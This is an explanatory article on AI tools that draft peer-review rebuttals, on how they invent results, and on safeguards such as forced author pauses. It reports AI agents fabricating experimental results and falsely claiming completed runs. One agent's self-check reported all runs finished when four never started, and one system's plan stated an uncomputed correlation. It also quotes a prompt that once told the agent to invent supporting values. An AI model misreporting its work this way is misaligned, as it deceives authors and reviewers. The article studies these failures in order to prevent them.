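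Something similar could happen with comment (c) if the authors let an assistant run LoRA during the response period. The training might crash the night before the deadline, when the assistant has already drafted a table with a row for LoRA. Access to the code lets the assistant run a real comparison, but it could also invent the LoRA results if the run fails.

MLR-Bench also examined ten papers by AI Scientist v2, another automated system, which used OpenAI's o4-mini. Human annotators checked the faults that two language models had flagged. Almost all of the AI Scientist v2 papers contained faked experimental results, as did more than half of the ten from MLR-Agent. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

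### Tests of late-2026 models

The most recent large test is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Scientists who work or have worked at US national laboratories proposed follow-up studies to 15 papers, nearly all their own, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents then tried to carry out each study and write it up. They had the original code and data, substantial computing power and no time limit. Their instructions included rules of conduct, one of which was that every number in the paper must trace to a log.

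Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity check, and all 21 came from three models. Each count in the table is out of 15 submissions, and one submission can have several faults.

| Model | Passed the integrity check | Numbers that contradict the evidence | False claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
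| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

A submission was rejected if it failed any item in the integrity rubric, so the rejection of 114 papers does not mean that all of them contained invented results. The most common fault, found in 90 submissions, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. In 85, numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, though Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in a sample that most unsupported numbers were real ones taken from the wrong place.

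The error closest to an invented experiment is a false claim of completed work, which appeared in 68 submissions, half of the total. Among the three models that passed at least once, it appeared in 7 of 45 submissions, including only one of GPT-6 Astra's papers. Late-2026 models therefore vary too much for a single rate to describe them.

An AI agent can falsely claim that its experiments are complete without making up a result. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two sizes each, but its launch script included only one size. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, using a list of experiments copied from that script. The program therefore reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent continued to rely on this check in later reviews of its work.

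The scores depend on which model does the grading. GPT-6 Astra graded all the submissions, including its own, which scored highest. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from another company regrade 30 submissions, it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had but ranked the companies' agents in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the total of 21. Verdicts also varied when the same model graded a submission more than once. Over four gradings of 52 submissions, GPT-6 Astra gave a consistent integrity verdict on 86.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 on 69.2%. The benchmark did not test any Gemini model or GPT-6.2 Astra.

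Two other studies from 2026 suggest that the way developers organize an agent's work also matters. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents write two papers, with one agent in charge of several others. They found five cases in which a subordinate agent hallucinated or misrepresented results. The agent in charge, which had specific instructions to double-check the others' work, caught all five before the final drafts. Two papers are very little evidence, but the result contrasts with Claude Fable 5's completion check, which copied its list of experiments from the script it was checking and so would repeat any omission in that script.

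Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, built a system that records the sources, code and experiments behind each claim. They measured "claim drift", an unresolved mismatch between a claim and the evidence cited for it. Their system's claim drift rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% across three research areas, lower than those of three other systems in every comparison. Like FabScore, claim drift covers more than invented results, and the developers were testing their own system.

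### The missing rate for rebuttals

No published study appears to have measured how often AI-written rebuttals contain invented results. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for research, says one-step rebuttal writing is prone to hallucination. Its figures for newer rebuttal systems measure other things, such as reply quality and planning accuracy. Ma and colleagues likewise say the advantage of their staged system is better coverage, faithfulness and strategy.

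The closest measurement is the factual-correctness score that Khatri and Patwardhan used. They divided each generated rebuttal into segments and had a language model judge whether each was correct, using the human authors' reply for comparison. All their tests used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from 2024. The judge might mark down an invented LoRA score that differed from the authors' result, but the measure does not separate inventions from other factual errors. The test also favored their author-guided tool, because they gave it the correct labels for each comment, including the type of reply the human authors had chosen. They reasoned that a real user could select these labels.

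The rates for papers cannot fill this gap. A research agent can run experiments, so it often has real results, even if it reports them wrongly. An assistant answering comment (c) has none for LoRA. But an author can read a rebuttal before posting it, and many comments require no new experiment. Even an accurate average over all the numbers in AI-written rebuttals would therefore be a poor estimate of the rate in replies to comments like (c), where the risk is greatest.

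## Separating critiques the paper can answer from those that need new experiments

An assistant can hold back a result for comment (c) only if it recognizes that the result is missing. Ma and colleagues' staged system, RebuttalAgent, separates critiques the paper can answer from those that need new experiments before it drafts a reply. Several language-model agents share the work, each with its own instructions.

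### Splitting the reviews into single concerns

One agent reads the reviews alongside a shortened version of the paper and writes a numbered list of concerns. Each entry has a summary of the problem, the reviewers' exact words, the parts of the paper involved and a priority from P1 to P3. A second agent looks for omissions and corrects the list.

The agent decides whether to merge entries based on what an answer would require. If two reviewers ask in different words why the authors used an L1 loss, the agent makes one entry, because one explanation will satisfy both. If one reviewer wants a comparison with baseline X and another wants a comparison with baseline Y, the agent keeps the entries separate, because the authors would have to run two experiments. The agent also splits a sentence that raises two problems, such as slow speed and low accuracy, into two entries.

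Merging critiques too broadly can hide a missing experiment. Suppose a second reviewer of the invented paper asks for a comparison with another method, which the appendix already includes. If the system merges this request with the one for a LoRA comparison under "comparison with other fine-tuning methods", it might treat the whole entry as answered and leave the missing LoRA run out of the plan.

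A critique's priority does not show whether the data needed to answer it exist. P1 covers fatal flaws, missing baselines and wrong mathematics, though the authors can correct a proof without running any experiments.

### Searching the paper and the literature

RebuttalAgent summarizes the manuscript paragraph by paragraph, and a checker compares each summary with the original to catch lost claims. For each reviewer concern, the system searches the summaries and restores the full text of the relevant passages, leaving the rest of the paper in summary form.

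Comment (b) shows why the full wording matters. A summary of the appendix might say only that results were stable over five runs, whereas the original paragraph gives the five accuracies. The planning agent receives those figures if the search selects that paragraph, but otherwise may never receive them.

Another agent decides whether to look for outside papers. It must search if a reviewer names a paper, mentions a method or dataset from elsewhere, or requests a comparison, ablation or baseline, or if the manuscript can't answer the reviewer's question. Comment (c) therefore requires a search. The system then looks for candidates on a public server of research papers, usually keeps no more than six, and writes a short brief on each. Each brief lists what the authors can safely cite and one or two "limitations or mismatches" between the outside paper and their own.

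For comment (c), a search could find advice on tuning LoRA, or LoRA's results on other data, but not the missing comparison. The search may even mislead, because several relevant papers about LoRA can make the comment look well supported.

### The fork between an argument and an action item

After RebuttalAgent gathers evidence, its planning agent checks whether existing data can resolve each concern. If so, it builds an argument from passages in the manuscript. If the concern calls for a new experiment or baseline, the agent must not state any result and must list the work as action items for the author, who can correct the plan before the system drafts the reply.

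For comment (c), a good action item would read: "Train LoRA on the same data with the same five seeds, tune it as carefully as our own method, and report the average and the range." This is specific enough for a colleague to run the experiment, and it contains no prediction about which method will win.

In one published case, RebuttalAgent worked as intended on a critique that needed a new experiment. A reviewer wanted the authors to validate a measure of how symbols combine meaningful parts by testing it on real-world ideograms. RebuttalAgent told the authors to collect 10 to 15 public ideograms, break them down by hand and compute the measure, and it gave no scores itself.

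The overview figure in the conference version by Ma and colleagues shows a to-do list with items marked compulsory or optional, beside a sample reply that reads, "We have conducted extensive new experiments." That would be true only if the authors had run those experiments between the plan and the reply.

Ma and colleagues do not report how often their system correctly decides whether a critique needs new experiments. They print the instructions for many of their agents, but not for this step. They tested the system with the splitting, the outside evidence or the checkers removed, and compared the quality of the replies. They did not test it with this step removed, so the main evidence that the step prevents invented results is a handful of examples.

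### DRPG's planner and its 98% accuracy

In *DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that begins similarly. It splits the review into concerns and retrieves 15 paragraphs of the paper for each. A language model then proposes up to five approaches to the reply without seeing the paper. Each is either a clarification, which points out an error or oversight to the reviewer, or a justification, which accepts the observation but denies that it undermines the work. A small neural network scores how well the retrieved paragraphs support each approach, and another model writes the reply using the highest-scoring one.

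Han and colleagues report that the planner is over 98% accurate at finding "the most feasible rebuttal direction." To test it, they extracted the line of argument from each human reply that had led reviewers to raise their scores, then mixed it with five that a language model had proposed. The planner picked the human one 98.64% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

This test measures how well the planner recognizes an argument that worked for someone else. It doesn't measure whether the finished reply is true, or whether the planner can detect a missing experiment. A version of the planner that saw none of the paper still chose correctly 61.55% of the time, so the human-written arguments must be partly recognizable without it. This is unsurprising, since they were written with knowledge of the paper and the model's alternatives were not. In actual use, the planner has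 to choose among proposals that are all machine-written.

DRPG has no branch for missing evidence. Han and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that authors commonly respond by running experiments or admitting a weakness, but they left out both options. They reasoned that language models already concede too readily, that a text-based system cannot run experiments, and that promising one could become a way to avoid answering the reviewer. The ban on promises should at least stop the system from committing the authors to a LoRA comparison without their agreement.

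For comment (c), a justification could still be honest if, for example, it argued that the paper's main claim does not depend on beating LoRA. A clarification is riskier. In one example from the instructions for proposing replies, a reviewer complains that an ablation is missing, and one of the sample answers is "we have actually included such experiment in the paper." A model without access to the paper cannot check whether this is true. Han and colleagues expect some proposals to be unsupported and rely on the scoring network to reject them.

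The network's confidence score is a weak safeguard here. If s₁ to s₅ are the support scores of five proposals, the confidence in proposal i is

exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₅)].

DRPG uses the winning proposal if its confidence reaches 0.8. Scores of 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0 give the winner a confidence of 0.93, and so do scores of −4, −8, −8, −8 and −8, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. A proposal with poor support can therefore pass if the others have even less. Training might teach the network to give similar scores to equally unsupported proposals, but the threshold doesn't guarantee it.

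About 62% of concerns passed the threshold in the experiments. For the rest, DRPG wrote a reply without a planned line of argument. The writing model still had instructions to correct the reviewer or defend the paper, so low confidence never led to a question for the author. Han and colleagues do advise authors to check the output before submitting it, and name experiments as a possible future addition.

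### Sorting the example comments

The three comments on the invented paper are fairly easy to sort. The table adds two harder cases, which are also invented. In one, a reviewer asks for the model's accuracy halfway through training, which the paper doesn't report. In the other, a search finds an outside paper that reports 82.6% for LoRA on the same test data, but with a larger base model.

| Case | Where the answer is | What belongs in the plan |
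|---|---|---|
| (a) Reason for the L1 loss | Main text | The authors' explanation and its location |
| (b) Variation between runs | Appendix | The five accuracies, from 83.2% to 84.9% |
| (c) Comparison with LoRA | Nowhere | An action item to run LoRA under the same conditions |
| Accuracy halfway through training | Possibly in saved logs | An action item to check the logs, and to repeat the run only if they lack the figure |
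| LoRA score from another paper | The other paper, for a different setup | A citation that states the difference, with the action item for (c) still in place |

If the reviewer in comment (b) wants a standard deviation, the authors can calculate it from the five accuracies without another run.

The halfway accuracy is harder because RebuttalAgent works from the manuscript and the reviews, not the authors' experiment files. From those documents, it can't distinguish an experiment that nobody ran from a measurement that the authors recorded but left out of the paper. A careless plan would include a new training run when the authors could quickly find the number in a log file. The first step in the action item should therefore be to check whether a record exists.

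A reply could misattribute the outside LoRA score by stating, "LoRA reaches 82.6%, 1.5 points below our method." The number is real, but the sentence implies that both methods used the same base model, and a link to the outside paper would make it more convincing. An honest reply could say that earlier work reports 82.6% with a larger model and that the authors have not yet run LoRA in their own setup. The published figure might be an acceptable baseline if the base model, data, training budget and test procedure all matched. RebuttalAgent's briefs call for one or two mismatches, which may be too few to establish that all four match.

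### When the sorting goes wrong

The more dangerous mistake is to treat a critique that needs a new experiment as one the paper can already answer. Suppose the invented paper's related work section says, "Methods that train few parameters, such as LoRA, often lose some accuracy." A search for LoRA would find this sentence, and a planner might turn it into "As the paper discusses, our method outperforms LoRA." The sentence is real and about LoRA, but it describes a general tendency and doesn't compare LoRA with the paper's own method. The plan would then have no action item for LoRA, and the author would have to notice that it was missing.

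To avoid this, the planner should check that the passage reports the measurement the reviewer requested and doesn't just mention the same method.

Authors can sometimes answer an empirical critique without new data. In one DRPG example, a reviewer objected that a dataset contained only 20 images, and the system replied that 20 were enough to show that the method could work. This reply may be a fair defense of a modest claim, but it gives no evidence about how the method performs on a larger dataset.

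The opposite mistake is to plan a new experiment for a critique the paper already answers. If the search misses the appendix, the plan for comment (b) might be "Train the model with five new seeds." This could take days of computing time and leave the authors with less for LoRA. Worse, the reviewer might never learn that the paper already contained the answer.

Listing an unnecessary action item is usually the less harmful mistake, because an author who knows the paper can delete it and no false result reaches the reviewer. The system should therefore list an action item when it is unsure. But a planner that did this for every comment would be useless, so anyone testing it needs to count both unnecessary action items and critiques wrongly treated as answerable from the paper.

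### The correlation in the showcase plan

Another published case shows that a system can list the necessary work and still include an invented result in its plan. The case concerns a real paper on fine-tuning, *How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning* by Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023).

Ren and colleagues studied fine-tuning in two stages. The first trains a new final part of the network, called the task head, while the rest stays fixed. The second trains the whole network. They define "energy" as the average gap between the network's predictions and the correct answers when the second stage begins. Their Proposition 1 concerns features, the internal representations that the network passes to the task head:

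average distance the features move ≤ c × energy,

where c is a constant. A reviewer had understood that the features move further as energy increases, thought that the proposition stated the opposite, and asked whether it was a mistake.

The authors could answer this without an experiment. The proposition gives an upper limit on how far the features can move. Low energy therefore restricts the movement, but high energy does not guarantee a large one. The paper also proves that this movement does increase with energy in a simplified linear network.

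For comparison, Ma and colleagues print a directly generated reply that gives much the same explanation in one paragraph. It also includes the sentence "We clarified the text around Proposition 1," which the model had no way to verify.

RebuttalAgent's plan also explains the upper limit, then proposes a new mathematical lemma, an annotated proof, and plots of energy against feature movement. Its to-do list includes measuring both quantities in four settings and calculating their Pearson correlation (how closely they follow a straight line) and Spearman correlation (how consistently they rise together). Some of this might strengthen the paper, but the reviewer had asked only about an apparent contradiction.

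The plan ends with a summary that describes "empirical scatter plots showing strong positive correlation (r > 0.9)," but the plots did not exist yet and the correlation had still to be computed.

The value above 0.9 is very probably invented, because the original manuscript does not seem to have reported it. The February 2023 version by Ren and colleagues shows the trend in plots and gives tables of distances, but reports no Pearson or Spearman correlation. The conference slides by Ren, Guo and colleagues, *How to Prepare your Task-head for Finetuning*, do not report one either. RebuttalAgent may have worked from an earlier version, the one that the reviewers saw. That could explain why both replies in the showcase square the distance in Proposition 1, which the 2023 version does not, though so could a mistake in reading the formula. But the plan presents the correlation as part of a set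 of new figures, which would make little sense if the manuscript already contained it.

Given the proof for linear networks, a strong correlation within a single setting would not be surprising, but a strong correlation across settings is much less certain. The table below gives results for one network that Ren and colleagues fine-tuned on three kinds of image. Lower accuracy after the first stage generally means higher energy, so the features should move further in each successive row.

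| Images | Accuracy on training data after the first stage | Squared distance the features moved |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic images | 92.7% | 5.25 |
| Sketches | 78.2% | 4.75 |
| Simple line drawings | 64.3% | 4.36 |

The distance falls instead, although it rises as expected in two similar tables in the paper, for networks with different initial training. This doesn't contradict Proposition 1, because the constant c can differ between datasets. But a correlation that combined several settings could easily be below 0.9, and the only way to find out is to calculate it.

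The plan also states that the authors can do the measurements with existing checkpoints (saved copies of a network) and without any training. Ren and colleagues do mention saving fine-tuned models in a small experiment on handwritten digits, but RebuttalAgent could not inspect their files to see whether they kept their other models.

Ma and colleagues offer their cases as evidence that action items reduce hallucination, and say that the system "does not generate results" when a concern calls for new experiments or analyses. In this case, the system correctly listed the calculation but then gave a result for it a few lines later. The error could easily spread to the reply, because the plan is part of the drafting agent's input. The agent must write a placeholder for any result missing from that input, but it could take the 0.9 in the plan as a result the authors had supplied.

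The wording of the plan makes this kind of error more likely because it assumes a result that no one has measured, namely that the correlations will "prove the positive trend holds in practice." A neutral action item would be "Calculate the correlation in each setting and report it, whatever its size or sign." If the authors agree to measure the relationship, the summary should say only that they will do so.

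## Stopping for the author before the reply is drafted

An action item keeps invented results out of a reply only if the system waits for the author to deal with it. If RebuttalAgent had turned its plan for Ren and colleagues' paper straight into a letter, the correlation above 0.9 could have reached the reviewer before anyone had calculated it. A forced pause stops the system until the author has supplied or approved something.

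### What makes a pause forced

For comment (c), the program that runs the drafting model can require an answer about LoRA and accept it only from the author. The program saves its work and waits for that answer before the model drafts a reply, so during the wait there is no draft that could contain an invented result.

An instruction such as "do not invent results" gives weaker protection than stopping for the author, because the model still writes a reply and may not follow the instruction. The writing agent in Jr. AI Scientist had such an instruction and still described experiments that never ran. An approval button does stop the program, but the author can click it without reading the plan, and the click gives the drafting model no new information about LoRA.

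| Safeguard | What must happen before drafting | How an invented LoRA result could still appear |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to invent | Nothing | The model disobeys |
| Approval button | The author clicks | The author doesn't read the plan, and the model fills the gap |
| Required answer | The author states what the team has done about LoRA and enters any results | The author enters a wrong result, or the model departs from the answer |

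Requiring an answer from the author helps when the model would otherwise write without the facts or guess at them. It doesn't control what the model writes afterwards, so the author still has to read the draft.

### How LangGraph saves its state and waits

LangGraph is a framework for building agents out of separate steps, called nodes. Its developer, LangChain, documents an "interrupt" function that can go anywhere inside a node. When the program reaches it, LangGraph saves the current state under an identifier, passes a question to the user and waits indefinitely. The user's answer comes back under the same identifier, and the function returns it to the node. LangChain recommends storing the state somewhere durable, such as a database, so the wait could last as long as a weekend of LoRA training.

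The developer decides what counts as an answer from the author. LangChain's approve-or-reject pattern accepts a bare True or False. Since version 1.2.12, LangGraph has also let developers attach a response schema listing the fields an answer must contain. LangGraph rejects answers that don't fit the schema if it is defined as one of several supported data types, but if the schema is a plain JSON dictionary, LangGraph passes it on for display without checking the answer against it. Two assistants could therefore show the author the same form, with only one of them rejecting answers that don't fit it.

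For comment (c), the schema could require the author to say whether the team has run LoRA and, if so, to enter the accuracy, the number of seeds and the location of the results file. It would reject an empty accuracy field but could not detect that an author had made up a figure such as 81.7.

The pause can fail to protect the author if a developer overlooks how LangGraph resumes. The interrupted node starts again from its beginning. If that node wrote the plan before asking for approval, the model will write the plan again once the author has answered, and the new version may differ from the one the author read. Planning should therefore have its own node.

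If one node asks several questions, LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order. If the order changes after the restart, LangGraph could attach the author's answer about run-to-run variation to the question about LoRA. LangGraph pauses by raising an exception, the signal programs normally use for errors, so a general error handler around the call would catch it and prevent the pause.

LangChain advises that when an agent is waiting on outside work, such as a job that needs approval in another system, the program should treat the user's response only as a sign that the user has returned. It should then look up the job's actual status and pause again if approval is still pending. A rebuttal assistant could likewise check whether a LoRA training run has finished before accepting "done" as an answer.

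### What RebuttalAgent requires of the author

Ma and colleagues write that their action items work by "forcing a structural pause," and that the drafting agent starts only after the author has validated the plan. But they call author feedback "optional" in the caption of their overview figure, and they ran their main experiments without human intervention because checkpoints would have been impractical in a large batch of tests. They regard the resulting scores as a conservative lower bound on performance in real use. The scores don't measure what a pause contributes, and the experiments show that the system can produce a complete reply without one.

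AutoLab, the laboratory where Ma and colleagues work, publicly released the code as *RebuttalAgent* (2026). According to its description, the author uploads the paper and reviews, looks over the proposed strategy for each issue, gives feedback in ordinary language and downloads the letter. The description mentions no requirement to enter a result or mark an action item as finished, so the tool as described would not prevent an author from generating the letter with comment (c) still open.

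The agent that revises the plan receives the author's feedback as free text, with no separate field for new results, so an author could enter the LoRA accuracies or just type "looks good." The agent's instructions exclude time estimates from the to-do list, so the author has to work out whether the experiment can be finished before the deadline. According to AutoLab, recovering a session after a server restart is also "best-effort" and may lose some progress, which matters if the author is away for two days running an experiment.

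### Replies with and without author input

Ruan and Gurevych used a system called REspGen to test how much author input changes a reply. Their 48 test exchanges came from EMNLP 2024, a conference on language processing, and in each one the reviewer had reported raising the score. Collecting information from authors during a live rebuttal was rarely feasible, so they simulated it by giving the model sentences that the authors had later changed in the paper, as if the authors had supplied them at the time.

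GPT-5 divided each reply into small factual statements and checked them against the supplied material. The table gives the percentage of statements the material supported. In the last two columns, the model writing the reply also had a plan of its main steps, such as answering a question or conceding a criticism.

| Model | Review only | Author's edits added | Edits in context, plus passages from the paper | Same material, with a plan | After automated refinement |
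|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 36.2 | 57.5 | 70.5 | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.8 | 61.8 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.3 | 76.6 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 72.0 | 73.8 | 75.4 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 68.9 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 69.5 |

Support rose sharply for every model when the author's edits were available. Some of the increase may come from the measure, because the edits also give the checker more text to search for support. An unsupported statement isn't necessarily false. The real authors' replies scored only 45.8%, presumably because the authors knew things that the supplied material left out.

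Even when the models were given the edits, their context and passages from the paper, 17% to 24% of their statements had no support, and another 3% to 6% contradicted the material. Ruan and Gurevych do not report separate figures for comments that required new experiments, so the effect on replies to comments like (c) is unknown.

They also invited the models to insert a placeholder wherever they needed information from the author. When given only the review, four of the models inserted one in 54% to 96% of their replies, but Phi-4 never did. A system that pauses only when the model inserts a placeholder would therefore never have paused for Phi-4. It is safer for the program to pause whenever the plan contains an action item.

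The last column of the table shows a risk that arises after the author has answered. GPT-5 scored each draft for directness, specificity and persuasiveness and suggested improvements, and the original model then rewrote the draft. Specificity and persuasiveness rose for all five models, but factual support fell for all five, even though the instructions also asked for better factuality. One published example of GPT-5's feedback included the suggestion to "include empirical evidence (evaluation results or ablations)." The original model received no new data with such suggestions, so it was in much the same position as the Jr. AI Scientist agent when a review asked for ablations. Drafting should pause for the author again whenever a suggestion calls for new evidence.

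In another of Ruan and Gurevych's examples, a reviewer asked what software had run some generated code and which document the authors had used in the test. DeepSeek-R1 wrote one reply from the edited sentences alone and named "a standard Microsoft Word document." With more context, it left placeholders for both details. GPT-5 gave the first reply scores of 4, 3 and 3 out of 5, and the reply with placeholders 2, 1 and 1. Ruan and Gurevych attribute the lower scores to irrelevant context. But the printed author input doesn't identify the test document, so the answer in the higher-scoring reply appears to be a guess. A pause before drafting would have sent the question to the authors.

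### Guidance that contains no results

With DEFEND, the tool built by Khatri and Patwardhan, the author instead confirms or corrects three labels that record whether a reviewer's comment is mistaken, what kind of mistake it makes and how the reply should respond. Khatri and Patwardhan compared four methods on 185 segments of reviews from four papers, scoring each method by the proportion of segments that a language model judged satisfactory.

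| Method | Factually correct | Refutes the reviewer where the authors did |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reply in one step | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Segment by segment | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Segment by segment, with labels predicted by the model | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Segment by segment, with correct labels | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Dividing the review into segments raised factual correctness by 13 percentage points. Predicted labels added only four more, and correct labels added another 12. The model predicted how the authors would respond with a precision of only 0.28, which is a good reason to ask them. But the researchers supplied the correct labels in this comparison, so no author used the tool.

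Even with correct labels, 26% of the segments failed the factual check, probably in part because the labels specify a position without supplying the facts to support it. One of DEFEND's labels for a response is "the task is done," which means the model should state that the authors have already done the work and point out where. If the invented paper's authors had since trained LoRA, that label would be correct for comment (c), but it wouldn't give the model LoRA's accuracy. During the pause, the author therefore has to supply the result as well as choose a response.

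DEFEND also shows the author a finished draft for each segment before asking any questions, and it begins the guided steps only if the author disagrees with that draft. An author could therefore accept a plausible sentence about LoRA without being asked anything.

### The author's choices for comment (c)

Suppose one LoRA run takes six hours and the team has one free GPU (these figures are invented, like the rest of the example). Trying four learning rates would take 24 hours and running five final seeds would take another 30, so a fair comparison needs 54 hours. The team could manage that if it began at the start of a two-week response period, but not on the last day.

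| Choice | What the author enters at the pause | What the reply can state |
|---|---|---|
| Run the full comparison | Results for all five seeds, and how the team tuned LoRA | The average and range for both methods |
| Run a smaller one | The result and the limits of the experiment | The result together with those limits |
| Narrow the claim | New wording for the paper | That the paper does not show an advantage over LoRA |
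| Decline with reasons | The actual reason | That the authors have not tested LoRA, and why the main claim does not depend on it |
| Promise later work | Who will run it, by when, and what the paper will report | That the authors will report the comparison, whatever the outcome |

A smaller experiment could stop after the 24 hours of tuning and report the best of the four LoRA runs. The authors' five runs differ by up to 1.7 points, so a single LoRA run one point below their average would be weak evidence that their method is better. The reply should give the number of runs so that the reviewer can see this.

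Narrowing the claim takes no computing time. It may be the best answer if the paper mainly shows that the method improves on the original model, but the co-authors have to agree to the change. An author who declines to run the comparison must supply the reason personally, because a model could easily invent one, such as that the comparison was beyond the team's computing budget.

DEFEND's menu is less suited to this case. Its preset responses to comments it classifies as valid include answering, saying that the work is done, promising to do it, conceding the point and playing the point down. Declining a request and leaving it for future work appear only among the responses to comments it classifies as faulty. The request for a LoRA comparison is reasonable, but the team may have good reasons not to run it, and an author who wanted to decline or defer it would have to override DEFEND's suggested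 response.

Conference rules also affect the choice. A full table of LoRA results can go into the revised paper at ICLR, but at NeurIPS it has to fit in the reply, and ICML's shorter messages have room for little more than a summary. CoRL discourages requests for new experiments, so declining one there should not hurt the authors.

ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for conferences on language processing, has authors respond to reviews before they submit a revision. For their EMNLP cases, Ruan and Gurevych told the models to follow this procedure, so a reply could describe planned changes but not claim completed ones. "We have added the LoRA comparison to the paper" would be false at that point even if the team had finished the runs.

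Whatever the author enters at the pause, ICLR still holds the authors responsible for a substantial falsehood written by the model.

### Promises the author has not considered

A plan full of action items can commit the author to work they never agreed to do. In one of Ma and colleagues' published cases, a reviewer complained that a theoretical section lacked clarity and rigor. RebuttalAgent proposed a rewritten proof, a flow diagram and several new experiments. One experiment was a robustness check over three values of one setting, three of another and three network architectures, or 27 combinations if the authors tested them all.

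By comparison, the only changes promised in the directly generated reply were moving some definitions into the main text and adding a box with the main point. RebuttalAgent's advantage is that the author can see and shorten the list of proposals before the letter is drafted. If the author doesn't shorten it, the letter-writing agent is instructed to follow the plan strictly, and the proposals may become public promises.

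Ma and colleagues' scoring rubric encourages long lists of improvements. A reply can earn four out of five points for constructiveness by describing three or more in detail, whether or not the authors have time to make them.

Chen and Gurevych estimate that authors break about a quarter of their promises, so an assistant should be cautious about adding more. A sensible rule is to leave every proposed experiment out of the reply unless the author selects it. For comment (c), the author would have to choose "promise later work" themselves, rather than accept a checkbox the system had already ticked, and name the person who will do it.

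A draft may depart from the plan the author approved. When Ruan and Gurevych gave their models a plan for the reply, only 39% to 55% of the moves in the finished replies matched it. Many of the extra moves were probably harmless, because the labels also cover thanks and summaries, but the study doesn't report how many were promises. The author should still compare the promises in the draft with those selected at the pause.

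### The cost in time

Pausing takes some of the author's limited time, but the pause need not be long. AutoLab estimates that a full run of RebuttalAgent takes about 15 minutes with a GPU and up to an hour without one, so the questions could reach the author on the day the reviews arrive. A system can also draft the replies to comments (a) and (b) while it waits for the author's answer on comment (c). LangGraph supports this parallel work and lets the user answer several pending questions together.

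The LoRA training takes much longer, at 54 hours, but a real LoRA result requires it with or without a pause. The other choices take minutes to enter, though the co-authors may need longer to agree on them.

If the deadline is an hour away and nobody has answered, the system should leave the reply to comment (c) blank and warn the whole team. Even "We have not tested LoRA" could be false, because a co-author may have run the comparison since submission. An unanswered comment may hurt the paper's chances, so any co-author who knows the state of the experiments should be able to respond.

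### Approval without reading

A pause also fails if the author approves whatever appears on the screen. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, a habit known as automation bias, and a tired author near a deadline has a strong incentive to do so.

Too many questions would make this worse. Khatri and Patwardhan's 185 segments came from four papers, an average of 46 per paper. In DEFEND, the author confirms up to three labels per segment, so an author who disputed every draft would face well over a hundred decisions. Forced pauses should be rare enough for the author to take each one seriously. In the invented example, only comment (c) needs one, because the author can check the answers to (a) and (b) against the paper when reading the draft.

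There is little direct evidence on how carefully authors read at such a pause. Six researchers who tried DEFEND gave it an average of 4.08 out of 5 for their sense of control, 4.25 for saving effort and 3.92 for factual accuracy. These are impressions, and a tool could save effort partly because its users stop checking. In a study by Ma and colleagues, nine researchers rated replies to 33 comments on their own papers. For faithfulness and argumentation, they gave RebuttalAgent 4.33 out of 5 and direct generation 2.88 when both used Gemini 3 Flash. But they rated the replies after the response period had ended, and had no other task. Neither study tested how many authors would miss a planted false result.

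An experiment could compare an approval button with a form that asks for the result and the name of its file. Authors would be given a strict time limit and a plan that contains an invented LoRA accuracy. Half would use the button and half the form, and the researchers would count how many invented results reached the final reply. The form should do better, because an author who looks for the file will find that it doesn't exist. It could still fail if the plan displays "81.7%" next to an empty box, since a hurried author may copy the number. The form should therefore show no predicted result and ask first whether anyone has run the LoRA experiment.

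The wording of the question to the author matters. In the plan for Ren and colleagues' paper, the invented correlation appeared in the last sentence, after a long series of reasonable proposals. An author asked only to approve the plan could easily have missed it. The question "Has anyone calculated this correlation?" would have been much harder to answer incorrectly.

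## Writing placeholders for results that do not exist yet

While LoRA trains, the author may want to draft the rest of the reply to comment (c). A placeholder is a visible mark, such as [TBD] for "to be determined", in place of a missing result. RebuttalAgent requires placeholders, but the example in its rule still includes an invented outcome, even though it avoids an invented number.

### The [TBD] rule and its example

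In the conference version of their paper, Ma and colleagues print the prompt for the agent that writes the letter. It forbids the agent to make up numerical results. If the reply needs a result that the agent's input doesn't contain, the agent must write [TBD] for the author to fill in later. The prompt gives this example, in which ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs for testing image recognition:

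"Our method achieves an accuracy of [TBD] on ImageNet, outperforming the baseline."

The accuracy is missing, but the sentence still claims that the method beat the baseline. Nobody can know that before the run, so an author who posted the sentence would be reporting a made-up result.

The wording around a placeholder is neutral if the sentence would be true whatever value the run produced. The example is true only if the value is higher than the baseline's score, so it assumes the result of the comparison. An author can test for this quickly by reading the sentence with an absurdly low number, such as 10%, in place of [TBD].

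### The earlier rule that required invented values

The fault in the example probably comes from an earlier draft of the prompt. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Ma and colleagues gave the agent the opposite rule. When evidence was missing, it had to "invent plausible, realistic values/results" that supported the author's argument and put an asterisk after each one. The example was the same sentence, with 85.4% and an asterisk where [TBD] now stands. A number invented to support the argument would naturally beat the baseline, and the conference version removed the number but kept the claim that the result beat the baseline.

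The main text of the January version already described placeholders such as [TBD], so the paper and its own prompt disagreed.

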